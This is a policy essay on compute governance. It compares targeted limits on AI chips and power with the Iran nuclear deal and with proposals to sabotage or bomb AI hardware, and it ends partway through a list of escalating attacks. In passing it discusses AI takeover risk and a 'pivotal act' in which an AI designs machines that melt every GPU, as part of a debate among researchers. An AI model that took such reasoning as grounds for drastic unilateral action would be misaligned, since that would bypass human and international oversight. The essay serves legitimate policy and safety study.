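# Targeted limits on AI chips and electricity as alternatives to drastic security measures

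## Why chips and electricity can be limited, and how to judge a limit

Modern AI systems need large amounts of specialised hardware and the electricity to run it. A government that considers some AI development too dangerous can destroy or ban that hardware, or it can limit how many chips are in one building, how fast the links between them are, which country they are in, or how much power they draw. Researchers call the study of such measures compute governance. The measures differ greatly in how much they burden the people and states subject to them, and in how much danger they avert. Much of the difference depends on how companies build and run AI.

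### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing work that goes into an AI system, or the hardware that does the work. The work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The total work a machine does is its speed multiplied by its running time, so a slow machine can finish a very large job if it runs for long enough.

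AI chips are data-centre processors that do huge numbers of these operations at the same time. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research nonprofit, converts other chips into H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

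Training is the making of a model. A program runs the unfinished model on text or images, measures its errors and adjusts billions of internal values, the weights, to reduce them, over and over. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate for any training run belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Many of the newest leading models have no estimate at all, so larger runs may exist.)

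If an H100 sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed, or 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it would need about 37,000 years to do that much computation. Finishing in 100 days would take around 136,000 H100s, or some 60,000 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s. Each B200 draws about 1,000 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a data centre with 60,000 B200s would draw about 120 megawatts. The chips also have to exchange results constantly through fast links, called the interconnect, or most of them would stand idle.

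Inference, or running a finished model, can be done on a far smaller scale than training. The model is a file of weights, and one with a trillion one-byte weights fits in the memory of a single server with eight B200s. Producing each word or word fragment takes about two operations per weight, here 2 × 10¹² FLOP. One H100 at peak speed can do this in a thousandth of a second, though memory slows it down in practice.

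So a limit meant to prevent a dangerous model from being created has to apply during training. Once the model is trained, anyone who obtains a copy can run it on hardware that fits in a cupboard.

Inference still uses a lot of compute in total, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That year, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. Running a million copies of a model at once would also take a great many chips. Within research, at least in 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a rule that covers only final runs would not limit the experiments.

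### Why hardware is easier to control than code or data

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for controlling compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost without taking it away from anyone. Chips are physical objects, so others can detect them, sellers can withhold them, and inspectors can count them.

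The largest sites are the easiest to detect because they need thousands of chips, a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the size of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It found up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI equipment, and put the site's computing capacity at roughly 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. On the assumptions used above, a hidden site of that size could still repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, but it would need nearly four years, which is a significant delay.

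Withholding chips works because they have to be shipped. A manufacturer can refuse an order, and customs officers can stop a shipment, whereas nobody can recall model weights once they are on the internet.

The FLOP/s on a specification sheet is a decent proxy for what a chip can do, but memory and interconnect matter too, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A limit set only in FLOP/s would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

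Electricity has some of the same properties. Utilities meter it, large users need a grid connection or their own power plant, and chips can't run without it. By late 2025, AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But power is a looser measure of danger than chips are, because chips keep getting more efficient. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, so a fixed limit in megawatts allows more computation with each generation of chips.

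Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem. Developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same ability with fewer operations, and some specialised models may be dangerous while needing little compute. Limits on hardware are badly suited to small dangerous models. They delay large ones, but the delay shrinks every year that the limit stays the same.

### Who makes the chips and who owns them

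AI chip production offers more places to intervene than most industries. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. All but Huawei have their chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The most expensive component, a very fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. Epoch AI notes that Huawei builds its chips through a separate supply chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei's chips made up about 6 per cent of the total in 2025.

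Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States hold most of the leverage over chip production. Most of the countries bound by a worldwide limit would therefore be accepting a control that others operate.

By the end of 2025 the five big designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that their combined speed was also roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since installation takes months. These estimates come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of the detailed figures behind them have ranges spanning a factor of two. They also go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, shipments of Google's TPU chips totaled 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything the world had bought by the end of 2025.

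Most of this hardware has a known owner. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to a particular company. (The shares match Epoch's shares of computing power, so they are probably counting H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.) Epoch estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that Google alone had about a quarter.

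Chinese buyers together own about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners holds the other 3.4 million. A twentieth of that 3.4 million, gathered in one place, would be enough for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Smuggling makes ownership even less clear. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025.

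A rule about how many chips may stand in one place also requires knowing where chips are, as well as who owns them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. It covers only big, visible sites, and a government with inspectors and intelligence services would surely do better.

### Blunt interventions and targeted restrictions

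A blunt intervention stops harmful and harmless uses alike. An air strike on a data centre, for example, stops whatever is running there, whether it is training a dangerous model or generating recommendations for a shopping site. A targeted restriction limits a specified physical quantity or use and leaves other uses alone. For example, a cap on the speed of the links between chips makes it hard to train one model across thousands of chips but has little effect on a hospital that runs a finished model on eight.

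Cutting a whole country off from AI chips is extremely indiscriminate, even though it physically hurts nobody. Such blunt measures do a lot of collateral damage, because most AI hardware probably has nothing to do with the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest likely went to uses such as advertising systems, smaller language models, image generation and biology.

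People disagree about whether any limit is necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone, and that governments should halt work towards it worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compare eight detailed proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI, nearly all of which include a register of where chips are. Others would use compute for more modest ends. Sastry and colleagues, who included OpenAI staff and academics, describe a dozen possible mechanisms and say they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

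On the other side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that attempts to keep it from most people will be hard to enforce and will concentrate power in the few companies that still have it. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Governments often raise another objection, that a country that limits itself may fall behind one that doesn't. That objection doesn't rule out a limit that binds both countries and that each can check, but someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would probably oppose that too.

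### How to judge a limit

Courts face a similar problem whenever a government restricts someone's rights for a public purpose, and many of them use a proportionality test. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court gave a clear version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had forbidden British financial firms to deal with an Iranian bank, which it suspected of serving companies in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Lord Reed, one of the judges, set out four questions, drawing on a Canadian judgment, *R v Oakes* (1986):

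1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? (Lawyers often call this the legitimate aim.)
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim? (Suitability.)
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim? (Least restrictive means.)
4. Does the harm to those under the measure outweigh its benefit, given how much it will really contribute to the aim? (Fair balance.)

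For AI hardware, the most important question is whether a less intrusive measure is available. This question is easy to misuse because, as Lord Reed pointed out, a judge can almost always think of a slightly milder measure. A milder measure is a real alternative only if it would still achieve the aim. For example, a cap on chip speed cannot replace a ban if smugglers can defeat the cap within months.

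A majority of the judges in the case struck down the Treasury's order because it singled out one bank for a risk that other banks also posed. A narrow measure can still fail the test if its choice of target is arbitrary.

Several safeguards that Sastry and colleagues recommend fit this framework quite well. They would exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, which makes a measure less intrusive. They would periodically revisit the list of controlled hardware, since a limit that made sense for one generation of chips may be pointless for the next. And they would use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs rather than punishing it afterwards.

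The analogy is limited because the test protects people and companies from their own government, and a judge applies it. Between states there is usually no such judge, and a measure that would pass the test can still fail because a government refuses to accept it. Older treaties are a fairly good guide to what governments ask for.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a limit set by treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. A limit imposed through the supply chain can work without consent, since a country without its own chip industry has little choice, but it gives that country a reason to build one.

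Countries also ask for equal treatment. India has refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, arguing that it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. For AI chips, it isn't obvious what equal treatment would mean. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The same ceiling for every country would fall almost entirely on the United States, while a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead, and each side could call the version it prefers fair.

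Reversibility matters because nobody is certain how dangerous AI will be. If the fear proves mistaken, a government can switch idle chips back on, but it can't recover chips that were destroyed. For the same reason, most arms treaties let parties withdraw. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. However, a limit that is easy to undo is also easy to abandon, so it gives the other parties less safety.

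Protecting secrets is similarly difficult, because an inspector who can see everything a data centre does can also see trade secrets and military work. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this through a confidentiality annex and "managed access", which lets a host cover sensitive equipment as long as it satisfies the inspectors in some other way. Data centres need an equivalent, and whether there is one that reveals enough without revealing too much is partly a technical question.

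Five questions combine the legal test with these political demands, and they apply equally to bombing a data centre and to having chips report their location.

1. What does the measure limit, and at what level? "Fewer chips" is not an answer, but a number of H100-equivalents in one building is.
2. What stays allowed? This separates targeted restrictions from blunt ones, and for many users it will be the only question of interest.
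3. Who holds the control? It may be the owner of the chips, the manufacturer, a foreign government or an international body, and the same technical limit can be acceptable in one pair of hands and intolerable in another.
4. What does the bound party reveal or lose? Its losses may include money, secrets, military options or the ability to change its mind later.
5. How much time or safety does the limit gain before it fails? Smuggling, better algorithms, hidden sites and plain withdrawal can all end a limit, and an honest estimate has to say which of them is likely to come first.

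## The Iran nuclear deal: limits on centrifuges and uranium instead of air strikes

Governments have tried both physical limits and force on Iran's nuclear programme. From 2016 to 2019, an agreement kept a few physical quantities, such as the number of centrifuges and the amount of enriched uranium, under fixed caps. The United States and Israel almost certainly sabotaged the programme before the agreement, and they bombed it after the agreement broke down. Inspectors were in Iran for most of this period, so this is the best-documented case of narrow physical limits being used instead of force.

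The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) is an agreement between Iran and Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union (together called the E3/EU+3). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, checked that Iran kept to it.

### The limits and breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make the roughly 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium required for one bomb, not counting the additional time to build the bomb.

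Iran accepted these main limits:

- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level, also for 15 years.
- For 10 years it would enrich with at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, an old and inefficient model. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but without uranium.
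- It would test newer centrifuges only in small numbers, and without building up enriched uranium.

Separate rules covered plutonium, the other bomb material. Iran agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak so that the reactor could not make weapons-grade plutonium, and to ship the spent fuel abroad.

Iran had to act before it received most of the benefits. By January 2016 it had eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016). The Obama administration estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to at least a year.

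A rough calculation shows how much each limit contributed. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 of them. The calculation assumes that an IR-1 centrifuge does 0.8 units a year and that Iran has either its old fleet of about 19,000 or the permitted 5,060.

| Uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent | 19,000 centrifuges | 5,060 centrifuges |
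|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 kg | 1 month | 4 months |
| 300 kg | 3 months | nearly 12 months |

(The official estimate for the top left corner was longer, partly because Iran would have needed time to rearrange its centrifuges.) Either cap alone would have left a breakout time of three or four months. Together they gave about a year, because a country with a small stockpile has to start nearly from scratch, which is slow with few centrifuges.

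The cap on enrichment matters because most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes at the beginning. Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent has already had about 70 per cent of that work done. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 99 per cent of the work is done, and 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could finish enriching enough for one bomb in under a week.

### Why these quantities, and what Iran got for them

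A uranium bomb requires enriched uranium, usually at about 90 per cent, but a country can run power stations and supply hospitals with uranium enriched far less. The deal allowed these civilian uses. Iran could make low-enriched fuel, produce isotopes for medicine and industry at the rebuilt Arak reactor, and buy fuel at market prices for a research reactor in Tehran that needs uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent. Fuel assemblies from Russia didn't count towards the 300-kilogram limit on Iran's enriched uranium.

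The quantities are also easy to check. Inspectors can count centrifuges, weigh uranium and measure its enrichment while the gas is in the pipes. The deal also banned work on nuclear explosives, but that ban is much harder to verify because a small team can do the work in an ordinary building.

The deal gave the IAEA a long-term presence in Iran, with electronic seals and online enrichment monitors. The agency could monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed a secret supply of both. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this monitoring and inspection at €10.4 million a year, which is very little for arms control.

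Military bases were the main thing Iran kept private, and inspectors had no routine access to them. Inspectors could ask to visit a suspicious site, but Iran could dispute the request for up to 24 days. The IAEA also had to follow its own confidentiality rules for what it learned.

In return, Iran regained access to oil markets, foreign banks, insurance and shipping, and could buy commercial aircraft. The other parties also accepted that it would continue enriching uranium, which mattered greatly to Iran. The deal included a way to restore United Nations sanctions. If one party complained of serious violations and the dispute went unresolved, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions' return. Iran said it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop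 complying.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water, a reactor coolant. The United States left the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them one by one, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put breakout time at one or two weeks.

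### How much should an inspector see?

Iran opened its centrifuge halls to inspectors but kept its bases closed. A general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Deals with enough inspection to catch cheats are rare, even though rivals should usually prefer them to an expensive arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

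Under a deal, inspectors must therefore be likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state doesn't try it. But they must not learn so much that the other side would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inspected state would gain 60 points by cheating successfully and lose 40 if caught. If inspectors catch a violation with probability *p*, the state's average gain from cheating is 60(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.6. Inspectors must therefore catch at least 60 per cent of violations to remove the average gain from cheating.

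Now suppose keeping the deal is worth 50 points to the inspecting state. Attacking is worth 20, plus 40*p* for the targeting information that comes with inspections. Attacking becomes the better option when 20 + 40*p* exceeds 50, or when *p* is above 0.75. Any detection rate between 60 and 75 per cent would satisfy both sides.

If the inspections had to cover military bases, the information might be worth 80*p* instead. The ceiling would then fall to 37.5 per cent, below the 60 per cent needed to deter cheating, so no level of inspection would work.

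Coe and Vaynman prove the general version with a bargaining model. They show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They also show that detection never has to be perfect. They expect deals without inspectors where spies and satellites can reveal enough, which is how they explain the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, since a half-built battleship is hard to hide.

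The historical evidence is fairly strong, since much of it consists of officials giving these reasons at the time. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections in Iraq even though it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam also relied on the palaces and security offices that inspectors wanted to see to stay alive, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the 1987 treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. They dropped an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time, and used a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one.

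Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran's nuclear plants hold few other military secrets, whereas access to its bases might have given the United States a list of targets. On this view, critics who wanted the deal to cover bases were asking for something Iran could not safely have given. A suitable level of inspection makes a deal possible, but it doesn't stop a new government from leaving. The American withdrawal in 2018 had nothing to do with what inspectors had learned, so the theory doesn't explain how the deal ended.

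### The record of sabotage and bombing

Stuxnet was a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It took over the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and changed their speed until they failed, while operators saw normal readings. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to making it. IAEA records show that Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service around the start of 2010.

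*The New York Times* reported in 2012 that internal American estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. Other analysts doubted it was nearly that long, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz. Inspectors stayed in Iran throughout, so outsiders could measure part of the damage.

The air strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collected official estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's early estimate was a few months, the Pentagon's was one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission claimed "many years". Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought Iran could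 resume enrichment in months.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Rebuilding three large plants takes much longer than restarting a few centrifuges somewhere else. The time Iran would need to build a complete weapon is a more useful measure, and Slattery, Landay and Banco reported on it for Reuters in May 2026. Before the strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months. Afterwards the estimate was nine months to a year, a gain of between three and nine months.

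The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, but the estimate had not changed after two months of war. Most of the new American strikes hit conventional forces, and the enriched uranium was probably too deep underground to destroy. The true delay could be longer than estimated, because Israel also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and nobody knows how well their replacements could make a bomb work.

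Because of the strikes, the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of the programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the bombing started, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency had verified nearly all of it, but now can't say where the uranium is, how much remains or whether Iran is enriching more.

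The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began, and by November 2026 they still had not seen the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the three months before that month's board meeting, the only site the agency inspected in Iran was the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

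Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". A government hiding uranium for a bomb would say the same, but the reason isn't absurd, because telling inspectors where a surviving plant is could also reveal its location to the Israeli air force. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, and bombing seems to have made it much worse.

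This doesn't prove that the deal would have done better than strikes in 2025, because by then it had collapsed and Iran was weeks from having bomb material. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Still, the deal kept breakout time near a year for more than three years and let inspectors see more, while the strikes set Iran back only months and left inspectors able to see almost nothing. The 2026 war also led Iran to severely restrict shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

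Negotiators have since returned to limits on uranium. Under an initial agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a temporary waiver of sanctions, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In November, mediators from Qatar and Pakistan reportedly proposed restoring the 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment. The evidence for this is thin, because *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats an anonymously sourced story by the broadcaster Al Arabiya.

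### Objections to the deal

Critics such as the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, objected most to the expiry dates. Even if everyone had complied, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and the limits on enrichment and stockpiles in January 2031. Barack Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran had better centrifuges.

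Supporters replied that some duties had no end date, including Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons, and that the parties could use the time to negotiate a successor. They also pointed out that the effects of bombing wear off. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on a successor deal that nobody had secured. The expiry dates were among the concessions made to win Iran's consent.

The second complaint was that the deal ignored Iran's ballistic missiles. Donald Trump gave this as one reason for leaving it. The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which only called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. The deal's defenders reply that Iran regarded its missiles as essential to its security, and that a missile without a nuclear warhead is much less dangerous. Adding missiles to the talks might well have resulted in no limits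 on either the missiles or the nuclear programme.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Iran kept both Natanz and Fordow secret until other countries or opposition groups exposed them. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing, since 2019, to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Much of that work dated from before 2004, and inspectors gathered important evidence of it in 2019 and 2020 using the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying under the deal. The deal therefore helped to expose past secret work, but it could never have ruled out a small new secret site.

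### Where chips resemble centrifuges, and where they don't

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concludes that the difficulties of verifying a treaty on large AI projects could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before. This would take preparation, above all developing ways to check hardware without exposing what is on it. Sastry and colleagues also compare chips with uranium, since both have peaceful and dangerous uses and few organisations can make the dangerous kind.

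Large data centres look fairly promising as targets for limits by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They are big and few, and most belong to private companies rather than armies. Inspecting one shouldn't reveal much that would help an enemy win a war, at least until armed forces depend on the same buildings. The Iranian caps also suggest setting limits that reinforce each other. They suggest counting capacity rather than machines too, because a thousand newer centrifuges can do the work of several thousand IR-1s, and chips improve much faster than centrifuges do.

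The biggest difference is that chips have no equivalent of the deal's 3.67 per cent limit on uranium enrichment. Uranium below that limit can't be used in a nuclear bomb, and enriching it further takes time and leaves evidence. A chip that serves advertisements one day can help train a dangerous model the next, without any physical change. A rule about chips has to create a gap between safe and dangerous uses artificially, for example by limiting how many chips can work together.

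Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs within narrow limits, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Breakout time for AI would therefore shrink even if every chip stayed where it was.

The numbers and politics are also less favourable for AI. Inspectors in Iran had to track about 19,000 centrifuges, most of them in storage, whereas the world had some 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Six powers with great economic leverage negotiated limits for one much weaker country. A deal on AI would have to bind the United States and China, and there is no stronger power that could offer either of them comparable rewards or impose comparable sanctions.

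## Destroying or sabotaging AI hardware

No stronger power can enforce a deal between the United States and China, so someone might try to destroy AI hardware instead. Proposals range from a thought experiment about melting every AI chip in the world to cyberattacks on a single training run.

### Melting every GPU

The most extreme version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't think anyone should try it. In 2022 he used "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI) as an example of a pivotal act, meaning a single action big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

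The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Suppose one careful laboratory learns to build it first. Yudkowsky expected that within about two years perhaps five others could build something equally dangerous, and the first laboratory's restraint would do nothing to stop them. An AI weak enough to be obviously safe couldn't stop them either. The laboratory would therefore need a powerful AI, and would have to get its goals right on the first attempt. (Researchers call this the alignment problem.)

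In Yudkowsky's example, the AI designs self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air and melt GPUs. He calls this unrealistic. Getting such machines to work all over the Earth without hurting anyone would be a huge alignment problem in itself, and he thought other pivotal acts would be easier. He chose the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act needs, and to acknowledge frankly that such acts are frightening.

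The machines would also have to prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, indefinitely. Destroying the existing chips once would only cause a delay. At the rate Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, about six days of deliveries would supply enough hardware for a 100-day training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, though installing it would take months.

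TPUs aren't GPUs, so machines that recognised only GPUs would miss them. Others in the discussion pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers would try to disguise AI chips as something the machines leave alone.

### Who should hold this power

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world may need a way to shut down reckless projects, but he objects to a laboratory planning to shut them down alone. In an essay on pivotal acts and its sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he describes how such a plan would affect the laboratory and its rivals.

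The laboratory would have to hire people who were willing to break into other companies' systems and destroy their property. One of them might then steal a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory. Rivals would also have a strong reason to hurry, since whoever finished first could destroy everyone else's hardware, and laboratories in a hurry take more risks.

Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts wrongly assumes that the laboratory has to do everything itself. Before anyone builds AGI, companies will probably have systems alarming enough to convince influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those people could help regulate the technology.

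He would prefer a "pivotal process", to which many states and companies each contribute. His example is a much more secure internet combined with a network of non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The network would shut down computers that appeared to be running rogue AI. Different institutions would design the devices, build them and install them in different countries.

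Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. A plan shared among many actors can involve as much force as melting GPUs, and may sound milder only because it leaves out the details. Another commenter thought such a device would amount to a missile with a small warhead. A false alarm could then mean firing one at a harmless data centre, perhaps in Russia or China.

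Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned what Critch meant by "safer". When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could cause, but the resulting shortage did much more. Bensinger thought giving up on pivotal acts might similarly make each laboratory less dangerous while making a catastrophe more likely overall. He expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless something stopped it, and he feared that extra steps would slow the most careful group.

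Bensinger also suggested a less destructive pivotal act. An AGI could help build fast computer emulations of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene in specific ones.

Much of this disagreement is about how much time there is. An international process will probably finish too late if a reckless laboratory is only months behind a careful one, but Critch's approach has a much better chance if governments become alarmed years earlier. Either way, a private laboratory seems a poor choice to hold this power, partly because its own government would probably seize the AI as soon as the laboratory used it. But Critch's example doesn't settle what to do about countries that refuse, a question any treaty on AI would face.

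### Air strikes on a rogue data centre

In TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He also wanted governments to track every GPU sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

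Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later, Yudkowsky clarified that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the country building the data centre had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He wanted the allies to announce this well in advance, because he thought unclear commitments had helped start both world wars. He also distinguished lawful force, which backs every law and treaty, from unlawful violence by individuals.

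This is a much narrower use of force than a pivotal act. Governments would control it, other countries would know the rule, and an attack would hit one building instead of every GPU in the world. The proposal still breaks with ordinary treaty law, since governments would use force against a state that hadn't agreed to the rule. Yudkowsky conceded that this was extraordinary and that he didn't expect governments to adopt it.

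He offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians disagree about this. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme. If that is right, the strike removed the most visible part of Iraq's programme and made the rest harder to find.

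### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states may restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

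A state that built a superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage any project that gets close to building one, and states that expect sabotage have less reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

The attacks would form a ladder, and a state would climb it only if milder steps failed:

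1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering that spoils a training run.
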